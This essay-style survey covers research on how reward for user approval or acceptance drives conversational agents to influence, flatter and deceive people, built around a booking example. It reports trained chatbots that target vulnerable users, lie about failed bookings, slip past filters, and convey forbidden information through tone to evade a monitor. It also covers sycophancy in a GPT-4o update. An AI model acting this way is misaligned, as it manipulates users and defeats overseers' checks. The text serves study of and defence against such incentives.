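The earlier formula for the next reply covers only elicitation, because the agent's words affect how a person with the wish z replies, P(xₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, z), but don't change z. Modeling influence requires another term, P(z′ | z, aₜ), the probability that someone whose wish was z has the wish z′ after hearing aₜ. If everyone who accepts the suggestion in the first town has really changed their mind, the suggestion changes a wish for the flight into a wish for the train with probability 0.8. But some customers may say yes out of politeness and still want the flight, and the agent receives the same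 reward for their replies.

Defining influence requires a baseline. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) compares the distribution of ways a person's wishes could develop under the agent's policy with the distribution if the agent had done nothing. If the two differ, the policy has influenced the person. This definition is exact, but it covers a lot of harmless behaviour.

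For example, someone who has never thought about night trains may form a preference only when an agent asks, "Would you mind sleeping on the train?" The definition counts this as influence because the preference wouldn't exist without the question. Yet the question doesn't push the person towards either answer. One way to check this is to ask similar people, "Would you enjoy sleeping on the train?" If they answer differently, part of the preference came from the wording.

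Survey designers face the same difficulty. Suppose one user in ten has no preference and takes whichever option comes first. "Train or plane?" will get ten percentage points more answers for the train than "Plane or train?" These users accept either ticket, so the agent gets the same reward from both wordings. But if the company made slightly more money on trains and the reward included the profit, training would favour naming the train first, and the agent would be influencing users through a neutral-looking question.

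A teacher's question can elicit and influence at once. A pupil who hears "What happens if you double both sides?" may use what she knows to work out something she didn't know. The question has then changed her beliefs, as she wanted. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build educational assistants and therapy chatbots.

Changes in belief also complicate the booking example. If the agent tells a flight customer that a strike has closed the airport, he will ask for the train, though he still wants to arrive on time. Carroll and colleagues think it strange to treat this as a change in his reward function. But a lie about a strike would have the same effect. They suggest that one could judge an agent's actions by what the person would want if his beliefs were correct, so that the agent gains nothing by deceiving him. This method requires someone to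 decide which beliefs are correct.

A person's later approval is also poor evidence that an influence was good for them, because the influence may have produced the approval. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is rewarded for her future satisfaction, so it learns to soothe her worries about health, which works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating fast food and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

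We can't always tell good influence from bad by its formal structure. In another example from the same paper, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who would hate this now but would want more once he believed them. The paper then uses the same mathematics to describe an AI personal trainer that nudges a tired user, who becomes energetic. Many people who would object to the first kind of influence would find the second much easier to accept.

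### Tracing the paths to the reward

Without deciding which kinds of influence are good, we can still ask whether a reward gives an agent a reason to exert them. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with causal influence diagrams. One node in the diagram is the agent's decision, one or more are its rewards, and the rest are other facts about the world, such as a user's opinions. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. An arrow from a fact to the decision means the agent can observe that fact when it decides.

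For the booking example, with the agent's first utterance as the decision, the arrows are as follows:

- The original wish and the utterance both affect the current wish.
- The current wish and the utterance both affect the reply.
- The reply affects the booking.
- The booking affects the reward. So does the current wish if acceptance counts, or the original wish if that is what counts.

When the reward depends on acceptance, an utterance can raise it by eliciting information (utterance → reply → booking → reward) or by influencing what the other speaker currently wants (utterance → current wish → reward).

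Everitt and colleagues say that there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable when controlling it is a means to more reward. To define this, take an optimal policy and imagine that the agent's decision has all its usual effects except on the variable X, which takes the value it would have had under some other decision d. Write the resulting reward as U with the subscript X_d. There is an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

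E[U_{X_d} | what the agent observes] ≠ E[U | what the agent observes].

In the first town, making the suggestion is optimal when acceptance counts toward the reward. If the agent made the suggestion but each person's wish stayed what it would have been after a neutral question, the expected reward would fall from 0.92 to 0.6. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the current wish.

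Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a reward. Allowing it means that at least one set of numbers consistent with the diagram produces the incentive, though others may not. The diagram therefore can't show that the suggestion becomes worthwhile at s = 0.65. It also doesn't cover side effects, so an agent with no incentive to change a person's wishes may still change them.

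Everitt and colleagues proved the criterion only for diagrams with a single decision, whereas a conversation contains many. Treating the choice of the whole policy as the single decision gives a valid answer but doesn't show at which turn the influencing happens. Another option is to analyse one turn at a time and assume a fixed policy for the later ones, but then the answer depends on the assumed policy. If the agent will book the train whatever the user replies, there is no arrow from reply to booking and no reason to elicit anything. The arrow appears if training later teaches the agent to use replies. Similarly, a remark that serves no purpose now may become useful preparation for a sales pitch the agent learns later.

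*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns a similar idea into a test of what an agent intends by an action. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. If an agent suggests the train, it intends the customer to accept, because it would do just as well to book the train without comment if acceptance were certain. If an agent asks "Train or plane?", it intends to find out what the customer wants, because it would skip the question if it already knew. It doesn't intend to change what the customer wants, because it would still ask if that were certain to stay the same.

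Ward and colleagues prove that the path criterion holds for intention too, again only for a single decision. They can also test for intention using behaviour alone, by supplying the outcome and watching whether the agent acts differently. They instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, the model hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but continued if the user proposed an apple.

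These single conversations illustrate the test, and one shows how it can mislead. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that the model had intended to teach him. More likely, the added sentence made the request look more dangerous. Telling a sales agent "I've already decided on the train" might likewise change its behaviour for several reasons.

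### Rewarding the original wish

The most direct remedy is to make the reward depend on what the person wanted before the conversation. In the booking example, this lowers the reward for the suggestion from 0.92 to 0.6 and leaves the reward for the question at 0.86. The agent still has a reason to ask, because it cannot see what the person originally wanted.

Everitt and colleagues propose a remedy of this kind for a system that recommends posts. If its reward is the number of clicks, it may gain by showing posts that stir strong emotions, since an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. They would instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The system then has an incentive to show posts the user would have liked anyway, and gains nothing by changing their opinions. The prediction must not include the effect of earlier posts,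 so they suggest training this model on posts offered one at a time.

Conversation is harder because the agent relies on what the customer says. If the agent is rewarded for satisfying his original wish, changing that wish no longer affects the reward directly. It still does so indirectly, because his current wish shapes his replies, and the agent uses those replies to choose a booking. If he changes his mind, the agent can no longer learn his original wish from his replies. The agent may therefore earn more by keeping his wish as it was, for instance by not mentioning a strike that would make him choose the train.

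Carroll and colleagues call the extreme form of this "lock-in." In one of their examples, Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when a developer records his preferences. A system rewarded for satisfying those preferences does best by continuing to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later loses interest. Recording his preferences again may not help, because by then the system may have kept him a believer. In another example, Charlie starts using a therapy chatbot while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot is trained on his initial preferences, it might encourage those patterns, even though he would have come to question them without it.

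More surprisingly, rewarding an assistant for serving a person's original wish can change that wish. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. He ranks a poet's life above any other, even though he knows it wouldn't make him happy, and he would hate it if he became one. An assistant that serves his present ambition should encourage him to write, and keep encouraging him after he has come to hate it.

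Outside a simulation, it is also hard to find out what a customer originally wanted. A company could survey a sample of customers before the conversation begins, but the wording of the survey could influence them too.

### Leaving out effects that run through the wish

A less rigid approach lets people change their minds but gives the agent no credit for changing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from what they call delicate state, a part of the world for which it is hard to write a good reward and which an agent could easily harm by acting on it deliberately. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Instead of trying to reward the right beliefs, they train the agent only on those effects of its actions that don't run through the delicate state. For the booking agent, with the wish as the delicate state, this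 works as follows:

1. Choose a default action, such as a neutral greeting.
2. Estimate what the user's wish would have been after the default action.
3. Calculate the reward for the agent's actual words as if the user had that wish.

The suggestion again earns only 0.6, because without it 40% of users would still have wanted the flight. If the designers keep the wish at its starting value in step 2, the method is the same as rewarding the original wish. But they can also estimate how wishes would change without the agent's influence. A user who hears about a strike on the radio then counts as wanting the train, and the agent loses no reward by booking it.

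Farquhar and colleagues show the effect in a toy problem where an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but somebody is standing on the short path, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and takes the short way. An agent trained with a path-specific objective takes the long way, because its reward for the short way is calculated as if the person were still on the path. If he falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

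Whether such an agent still has a reason to ask depends on what its designers treat as delicate. If only the user's wish is delicate, a question keeps its full value of 0.86, because its benefit comes through the user's reply. If the designers are more cautious and treat everything the user says as delicate, the calculation uses the reply that would have followed a neutral greeting. That reply reveals nothing, so a question earns only 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and the agent would never ask. The designers therefore have to distinguish the user's wish from the words that express it if they want to remove influence but keep elicitation.

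That separation is difficult to compute. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single time step, even experiments cannot in general identify these effects without further assumptions. For a booking agent, one would have to know how a customer would have answered the second question if the first had not changed her wish, and nobody can observe that. A simulation can calculate that answer if the wish is a separate variable, but a language model playing the user has no such variable apart from the goal written in its instructions. The default action is also hard to define, since it isn't obvious what doing nothing means for an assistant whose job is to talk.

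Removing the incentive to influence people is not enough if ordinary good behaviour also changes them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on simulated users who grow more interested in any topic they see. Three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing recommendation accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable if unintended effects on it are unlikely to be bad, and they admit that stability is hard to prove. A booking agent that always asks "Train or plane?" in that order would still sell extra train tickets to people with no preference, even if it gained nothing from those sales.

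### Short horizons and foresighted approval

The same first author and a different team take another approach, which limits how far ahead training rewards an agent for the results of its words. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine "myopic optimization" with "non-myopic approval". For each action the agent receives its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. Training then maximises only this sum,

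immediate reward + approval,

and passes nothing back from later steps. They suggest a turn of dialogue as a natural step. As with the foresighted rater discussed earlier, the agent keeps its reason to ask if the overseer sees the point of the question.

Training with MONA removes the agent's incentive to make users easier to persuade later. Suppose a plain suggestion persuades only 20% of flight customers, but 95% accept if the agent first spends a turn chatting about cancelled flights. If acceptance is rewarded, the two-turn approach earns 0.6 + 0.38 − 0.1 = 0.88, slightly more than asking, so ordinary reinforcement learning would favour it. With MONA, the chat earns −0.1 plus whatever approval the overseer gives it. An overseer who sees no use in the chat gives it no approval, even without recognising it as manipulation.

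Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem. An ordinary agent has control incentives on all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has none beyond the current step. One of their experiments comes close to persuasion, though none is about it. A language model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It summarised an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures. With MONA it did not, and its decisions were about as accurate as they could be without knowing nationality.

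Farquhar and colleagues' method still allows the leading suggestion, because the suggestion works in a single turn. If the immediate reward includes the user's acceptance, the suggestion earns 0.92 at once, more than the question does. Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't prevent such one-step problems, including sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. The designers could leave acceptance out of the reward and have the overseer judge the suggestion, but the overseer would then have to notice that it is leading. The agent would also have an incentive to make its words look helpful to the overseer.

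The approval must not depend on the actual outcome. Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring the rewritten loan applications by passing them to a frozen model and checking its decisions. The agent learned to sway the frozen model through the tone of the summary, and the problem returned. CollabLLM also scores one reply at a time, but it does so by simulating the rest of the conversation. Farquhar and colleagues expect simulation with the agent's own policy to create much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. CollabLLM guards against influence mainly by measuring task success against a goal that the simulated user had from the start.

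With foresighted approval, the agent learns only what the overseer can foresee. Suppose "Do you have much luggage?" revealed the wish 95% of the time. Asking it would earn 0.88, more than "Train or plane?", but if the overseer thought it irrelevant, the agent would never learn to use it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend their method for current systems, whose bad habits they expect developers can still detect and correct. Developers could also extend the horizon by a few steps. Two turns would be enough for the booking agent to learn from experience that questions increase its reward, but also enough for it to learn the chat about cancelled flights.

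Carroll and colleagues show that a short horizon has several effects and doesn't always reduce influence. An agent that looks only one step ahead can't learn a form of influence that takes three steps. It also has no time to make up for an initial loss of reward. In one example, the agent loses 100 reward on Bob's first conspiracy theory and gains 100 on each later one, so converting him yields a net gain only from the third step. But a short horizon also hides damage that appears later. An agent that considers only immediate reward will choose clickbait because it attracts attention right away, even though it later erodes trust.

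Whether a longer horizon discourages the leading suggestion depends on how customers later react to it. Suppose each customer talked out of a flight feels cheated and takes his later business elsewhere, reducing the agent's later reward by L. The suggestion then has an expected reward of 0.92 − 0.32L, which is less than that of asking if L is above about 0.19. This loss doesn't affect the training of an agent whose horizon is one conversation. But if the customers come to like trains, there is no loss, and a longer horizon gives the agent no reason to stop making the suggestion.

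### When the wish is supposed to change

All three designs must settle whose judgement counts when a person changes. Assistance games avoid the question by assuming that what the human wants stays the same. Carroll and colleagues model the change. In their dynamic reward Markov decision process, the person's state of mind θ can change at every step, with a probability P(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) that depends on what the agent does. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so a person can value the same action differently in different states of mind.

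They then compare eight ways of choosing which reward function counts. One gives priority to a particular state of mind, and its results depend on which state is chosen. The table shows the best policy under each of the other seven for Bob, who doesn't yet believe in conspiracy theories; Derek, who hasn't yet become a poet; and a reader who still trusts the system's recommendations.

| What counts | Bob | Derek | The reader |
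|---|---|---|---|
| The wish at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | News, with clickbait at the last step |
| The final wish | Converts him | Makes him a poet until the last step | News |
| The initial wish | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
| The wishes the person would have had anyway | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
| The wish at each moment, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
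| The wish at each moment, with no influence allowed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Every possible wish must prefer the policy to inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

Only the last two avoid all the bad outcomes, and they do it by always choosing the default action. A ban on all influence would also stop an agent from asking an undecided traveller whether he would mind a night train, since the question might give him a preference he wouldn't otherwise have.

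The last rule allows influence as long as no version of the person would rather have had no agent at all. Carroll and colleagues like it because it doesn't require anyone to say which influence is legitimate, but they warn that it may permit only inaction. In the booking example, suppose a customer wants the flight, but a suggestion could make him want the train. Suppose also that a wrong ticket is worth −1 and no ticket is worth 0. The agent may not book the train, because the customer's present self would be better off without the agent. It may not book the flight he asked for either, because the self who would have wanted the train would also be better off without the agent. If a wrong ticket is worth 0 instead, the rule permits both bookings and the leading suggestion.

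## Experiments in which agents learned to influence the speaker

The leading suggestion in the booking example is hypothetical, but researchers have trained agents that learned similar tactics. In most of these experiments the reward was another speaker's approval or choice, though in the earliest it was winning a game.

### Bluffing in a trading game

In *Learning non-cooperative behaviour for dialogue agents*, Efstathiou and Lemon (2014) built a game in which two players trade wheat, sheep and rock one for one, and the first to collect their target set wins. The learning agent needed wheat and rock. Its opponent, which followed fixed rules, needed wheat and sheep. Neither could see what the other held. The agent received 1,000 points for a win or a draw and −100 for a defeat, and it trained for 5.5 million games.

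At first, the agent could only propose, accept and refuse trades. Efstathiou and Lemon then let it also say "I really need wheat" (or sheep, or rock), and programmed the opponent to treat such remarks as true. After "I really need sheep", the opponent became less willing to part with sheep and more willing to part with wheat and rock. The agent needed wheat and rock but not sheep, so this lie made it easier to get what it needed. It also often said that it needed wheat, which was true but concealed its need for rock.

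Over 20,000 test games, the agent's win rate rose from 49.2% to 55.6%, while the opponent's fell from 45.6% to 41.4%. The 10.5% improvement reported in the paper's abstract is the growth in the agent's lead, from 3.6 to 14.1 percentage points.

Efstathiou and Lemon never rewarded the agent for misleading its opponent. But they wrote the misleading sentences in advance, and the opponent could not learn from being fooled. An opponent that adapted might soon ignore such sentences, which would lead to the babbling outcome described earlier. The experiment shows that a reward for winning can make an agent choose misleading sentences that are available and effective, but not that an agent would come up with them itself.

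### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

A language model writes its own sentences, so it can learn tactics that nobody has listed. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to earn the approval of simulated users in four settings.

| Setting | Situation | Turns | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
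| Therapy-talk | The user wants to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling, and likes to hear encouragement | 1 | To encourage the habit |
| Booking-assistance | The booking tool always fails, but the user can't see the error | 2 | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Action-advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and tends to give higher ratings after trying it | 2 | To leave out the risks |
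| Political-questions | The user's question reveals a political opinion | 1 | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Training repeated the following steps:

1. The chatbot holds conversations that begin from openings written by another language model. No opening appears twice.
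2. A language model playing the user rates each of the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The program averages the ratings over each conversation. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) makes the chatbot's replies in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely. Unlike DPO, it doesn't need pairs of replies to the same message.

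In the action-advice setting, another model also estimates the probability that the user will follow the harmful course after hearing the advice. The program uses that probability to decide at random whether the user does so. The chatbot can therefore raise a later rating by changing what the user does.

Before training, the chatbot almost always behaved well, though it gave some bad advice in the action-advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The same happened with Gemma-2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

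Only some of this is influence in the sense used here. The action-advice chatbot changed what people chose to do, and the booking chatbot gave them false beliefs. But the therapy users already wanted encouragement, and the political users already held their opinions, so the chatbot could earn approval by agreeing with them. Williams and colleagues call what they found "feedback gaming" instead of "feedback tampering" because their chatbots mostly exploited how users gave ratings rather than changing what users valued.

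The booking chatbot's tactics also show that an agent can ask a question without trying to learn anything. Mentioning the error usually brought a low rating. The chatbot avoided this by saying that the booking had gone through or by raising doubts, for instance about the weather in New York. Sometimes it acted as if it had never tried to make the booking and asked the user for more details, which could not help because the tool always failed. A developer who treated more questions as a sign of better assistance would have counted this evasion as an improvement.

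### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

A chatbot that encouraged every user's bad habits would soon attract complaints, so Williams and colleagues also trained the therapy chatbot with a mixed population of simulated users. Some rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest rewarded sound advice. The chatbot had access to notes on each user, which described the first group as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the second as independent.

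Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It behaved about as harmfully towards vulnerable users as when they were far more numerous.

The booking example shows why this increases reward. Suppose the agent earns 1 when a customer accepts its recommendation, 2% of customers accept whatever it recommends, and nobody else can be swayed. Recommending the train to everybody earns 0.608 on average, far less than the 0.86 from asking. But an agent that recognises the 2% can earn 1 from each of them and still ask the others. Its average reward rises only from 0.86 to 0.8628, so a developer who monitors the average would hardly notice.

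Notes that call users gullible make them easy to recognise, so Williams and colleagues tried subtler cues, with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. For example, vulnerable users had a lucky red armband and the others had a blue whistle. The chatbot learned to target the red group, and did so faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

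In another version, the chatbot had no notes, and the users' opening messages hardly differed. It struggled to tell the groups apart in one turn but did so easily in two turns. When the openings were identical, it could distinguish users only by their later replies, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

In these last two versions, the chatbot used replies much as an agent does when learning what a customer wants. An agent can use replies to work out which ticket to buy for a customer, or whether a particular customer will believe a false claim. Training an agent to read people well could therefore also make it better at choosing whom to mislead, if the reward favours misleading anyone.

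The targeted behaviour was also hard to detect. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model on two standard benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxic language. These tests contained none of the cues that set off the harmful replies.

Williams and colleagues also had the trained models reason in a private scratchpad before replying. The models usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when that required misreading the user's situation, and rarely stated a harmful aim. A model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect how it reached its answer, so this is weak evidence about whether the models meant to manipulate anyone. But it shows that reading the scratchpad would not reliably reveal the harmful behavior.

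### Safety data and filters

Developers could try to keep user feedback as a reward while removing its bad effects. Williams and colleagues tested two ways of doing this.

They first mixed examples of safe behaviour into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the benchmarks, which could give developers a false sense of security.

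The researchers then used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in several settings, but no version of the filter worked well everywhere. In the booking setting, the filter had access to the failed bookings, and the researchers had instructed it to treat hiding an error from the user as deceptive. It stopped the chatbot from claiming false successes, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of booking, which the filter seldom caught.

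*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, an online post with the same title as the paper, distinguishes this failure from a more surprising one. In the therapy setting, the filter recognised and removed most harmful conversations, yet the chatbot still became extremely harmful. In the remaining conversations, slightly more indulgent replies earned higher ratings than stricter ones. The chatbot apparently learned this tendency and became much more indulgent than any example it had trained on. Eventually, the filter was rejecting almost all of its therapy conversations.

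If this explanation is right, removing every harmful example may not be enough when the ratings of acceptable replies consistently favour those closer to being harmful. The same filter could still block bad replies when the chatbot is in use, at least in settings where the filter recognises them.

Training an agent on one reward may also change how it behaves in other settings. Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot trained only in the action-advice setting also lied about bookings. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a language model for its own payoff in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any single round by betraying the other, though both do better if they cooperate. The model learned to betray its cooperative partner, and it then behaved more selfishly in other tests, such as deciding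 how to divide money with someone else.

### How much the simulated users prove

Williams and colleagues trained their chatbots on ratings from simulated users, not real people. They designed those users to reward harmful replies, so the experiments can't show how often real users would do the same. Some details are also unrealistic, since real booking tools don't fail every time and trying something harmful doesn't usually make people rate a chatbot more highly.

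The researchers reply that their argument needs only a small minority of people who give such ratings, and there are plausible reasons to expect one. People like to hear they are right, often rate a reply before they have felt its consequences, and can't see everything a chatbot does. The researchers add in their post that the number of vulnerable users may matter more than their share, because a model needs enough examples to learn from, and 2% of a very large user base would supply many.

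This is a reasonable answer to the objection that such users are too rare to matter. But the simulated users differed from each other in consistent ways, and one language model supplied nearly all the ratings. Real people rate few replies, and their ratings are affected by mood and accidental clicks. A cue that perfectly separates two simulated groups may be only loosely related to how real people rate. The training signal from a vulnerable minority would then be weaker, and the chatbot would need more data to learn from it.

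In a 2024 study that Williams and colleagues cite, Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can make language models better at convincing human annotators that wrong answers to factual and programming questions are right. The annotators were paid to judge answers, and the model usually knew nothing about them. Williams and colleagues expect users to be easier to exploit because they reveal much more about themselves during a conversation.

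The models are also old and small by current standards. A more capable model might find subtler tactics, or its safety training might be harder to undo. We can't tell from these experiments which effect would be stronger.

### Rewarding an audience's choice

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou rewarded language models for being chosen by an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. They worked from a real product description, candidate biography or article, and were instructed to stay truthful.

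For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people, who commented on both and chose one. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the message most of them preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict their comments. The reward depended entirely on the audience's choices, but the audience never answered the model and the model never had a second turn, so there was no conversation.

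The table shows the results of training with text feedback. The last two columns give the share of messages in which another model, GPT-4o, found claims that misrepresented the product or spread disinformation.

| Task and model | Choices won against the untrained model | False or misleading before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen3-8B | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
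| Elections, Qwen3-8B | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Dishonesty rose in five of the six cases, but usually not by much. Llama wrote about three more misleading sales pitches out of 1,024, which is within the variation between repeated checks of the untrained model. Qwen's social media posts are the clearest example of harm. In one, it changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

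The figures in the abstract sound more dramatic, partly because they are relative. The abstract reports the increase in Qwen's false posts from 1.7% to 4.8% as "188.6% more disinformation". For sales and elections, it also pairs gains and harms from different training runs. The 6.3% increase in sales comes from Llama trained with the simpler method, while the 14% increase in deceptive marketing comes from Llama trained with text feedback.

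The table also suggests that the models won mainly by writing more appealing messages, not by making false claims, although some invented details came with the new style. Llama's sales pitches won 55.9% of the choices, 5.9 percentage points more than half, while the share with misleading claims rose by only 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had won, this would explain only a small part of the gain. This reasoning assumes that GPT-4o did not miss most of the false claims.

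El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, education and income instead of personal biographies. The gains in popularity persisted, but dishonesty increased less consistently. Misleading sales pitches again became more common, while disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average.

Real people also chose the trained Llama model's new product descriptions over the old ones in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly its share in simulation. This shows that persuasive skill learned from a simulated audience can transfer to people, but not that false claims made people more likely to choose a pitch.

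### Rewarding users for staying

A company can also reward a chatbot when people keep talking to it. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) did this on the Chai app, where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters.

Irvine and colleagues trained a small reward model on past conversations to predict how users would react to a chatbot's reply. The chatbot then wrote four possible replies to each message, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. The chatbot's parameters did not change, so this was selection among replies rather than reinforcement learning. They describe it as a step towards training with PPO.

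In a live experiment, the app randomly assigned new users to different reward models. The table compares each with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicts | Average conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't request a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

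Rewarding longer conversations produced the longest ones, but had the smallest effect on whether people still used the app a month later. Users' requests for a different reply gave the company information about quality that conversation length didn't capture. So a signal from the next turn can be a poor predictor even of the later results a company wants.

Irvine and colleagues did not measure honesty or whether users were better off. A conversation may last longer because the replies are more interesting or because the chatbot makes it hard to leave. The reward model gives the same score in both cases, just as the booking agent earns the same reward from a willing customer and a persuaded one. The experiment therefore shows that selecting replies for people's reactions changes what real users do, but it does not show whether this manipulates them.

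### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case outside an experiment is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

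OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), says that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, and that each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

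OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed to the problem in combination with the others. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI said it had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

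Other accounts give a simpler explanation. A DeepLearning.AI article, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, says that OpenAI named overtraining on short-term feedback, specifically thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as the cause, which is firmer than OpenAI's own wording. Neither of OpenAI's posts gives results for the same update without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the ratings made.

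The GPT-4o episode shows that user approval can reward agreement, but it does not show targeted manipulation. Like the experiments by Williams and colleagues, it involved user ratings and a model that agreed too readily. But OpenAI did not report that GPT-4o had learned to identify vulnerable people and treat them differently.

OpenAI missed the problem in testing partly because its tests, like the reward, measured approval, so a model that had learned to win approval would pass them. The small group of users who tried the update early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results.

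### Training that lowered deception

Conversation-level training can also make an agent more honest if the reward measures deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of deception based on what the listener ends up believing.

In one task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. Only the seller knows the house's true features. After each of the seller's turns, a language model estimates the buyer's beliefs. Belief misalignment is the difference between those beliefs and the truth.

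Suppose the house has no garage, but the buyer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it has one. If the seller claims there is a garage, the buyer's estimate might rise to 95%, further from the correct value of 0%. If the seller admits there isn't one, the estimate might fall to 5%, closer to the correct value. Both answers move the estimate by 45 percentage points, so an earlier measure that counts only the size of the change would treat the honest and the dishonest seller alike.

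Belief misalignment can also detect a misleading remark that contains no plainly false statement. For example, a seller who describes a small house as having "ample room" may mislead the buyer about its size. Abdulhai and colleagues found that belief misalignment agreed with human judgments of deception more closely than the other measures they tested.

In one comparison, eight language models behaved deceptively in about 26% of dialogue turns, even when they had apparently harmless goals. Models trained on human feedback still deceived at an average rate of 43%. That doesn't prove that human feedback caused the deception, since such models differ from others in many ways.

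Abdulhai and colleagues then trained a model in conversations of several turns, rewarding it for avoiding deception. They report 77.6% less deception than in other instruction-tuned models. The listener in these conversations was a language model that had no reason to suspect a lie, so the result may not hold for human listeners. As with the rewards for informative replies, the training program needs access to the true facts, in this case about the house.

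### Bad rewards or long conversations?

These results may show only that agents learn bad behaviour from bad rewards, whether or not they are trained over the whole conversation. Much of the evidence supports this view. Williams and colleagues call imperfect feedback the root cause. Two of their four settings had only one turn, as did El and Zou's experiments, and OpenAI describes its training as rating individual responses. Reward for the next turn alone can therefore produce flattery and false claims. The work on deception also shows that training over several turns can reduce dishonesty when the reward is designed to do so.

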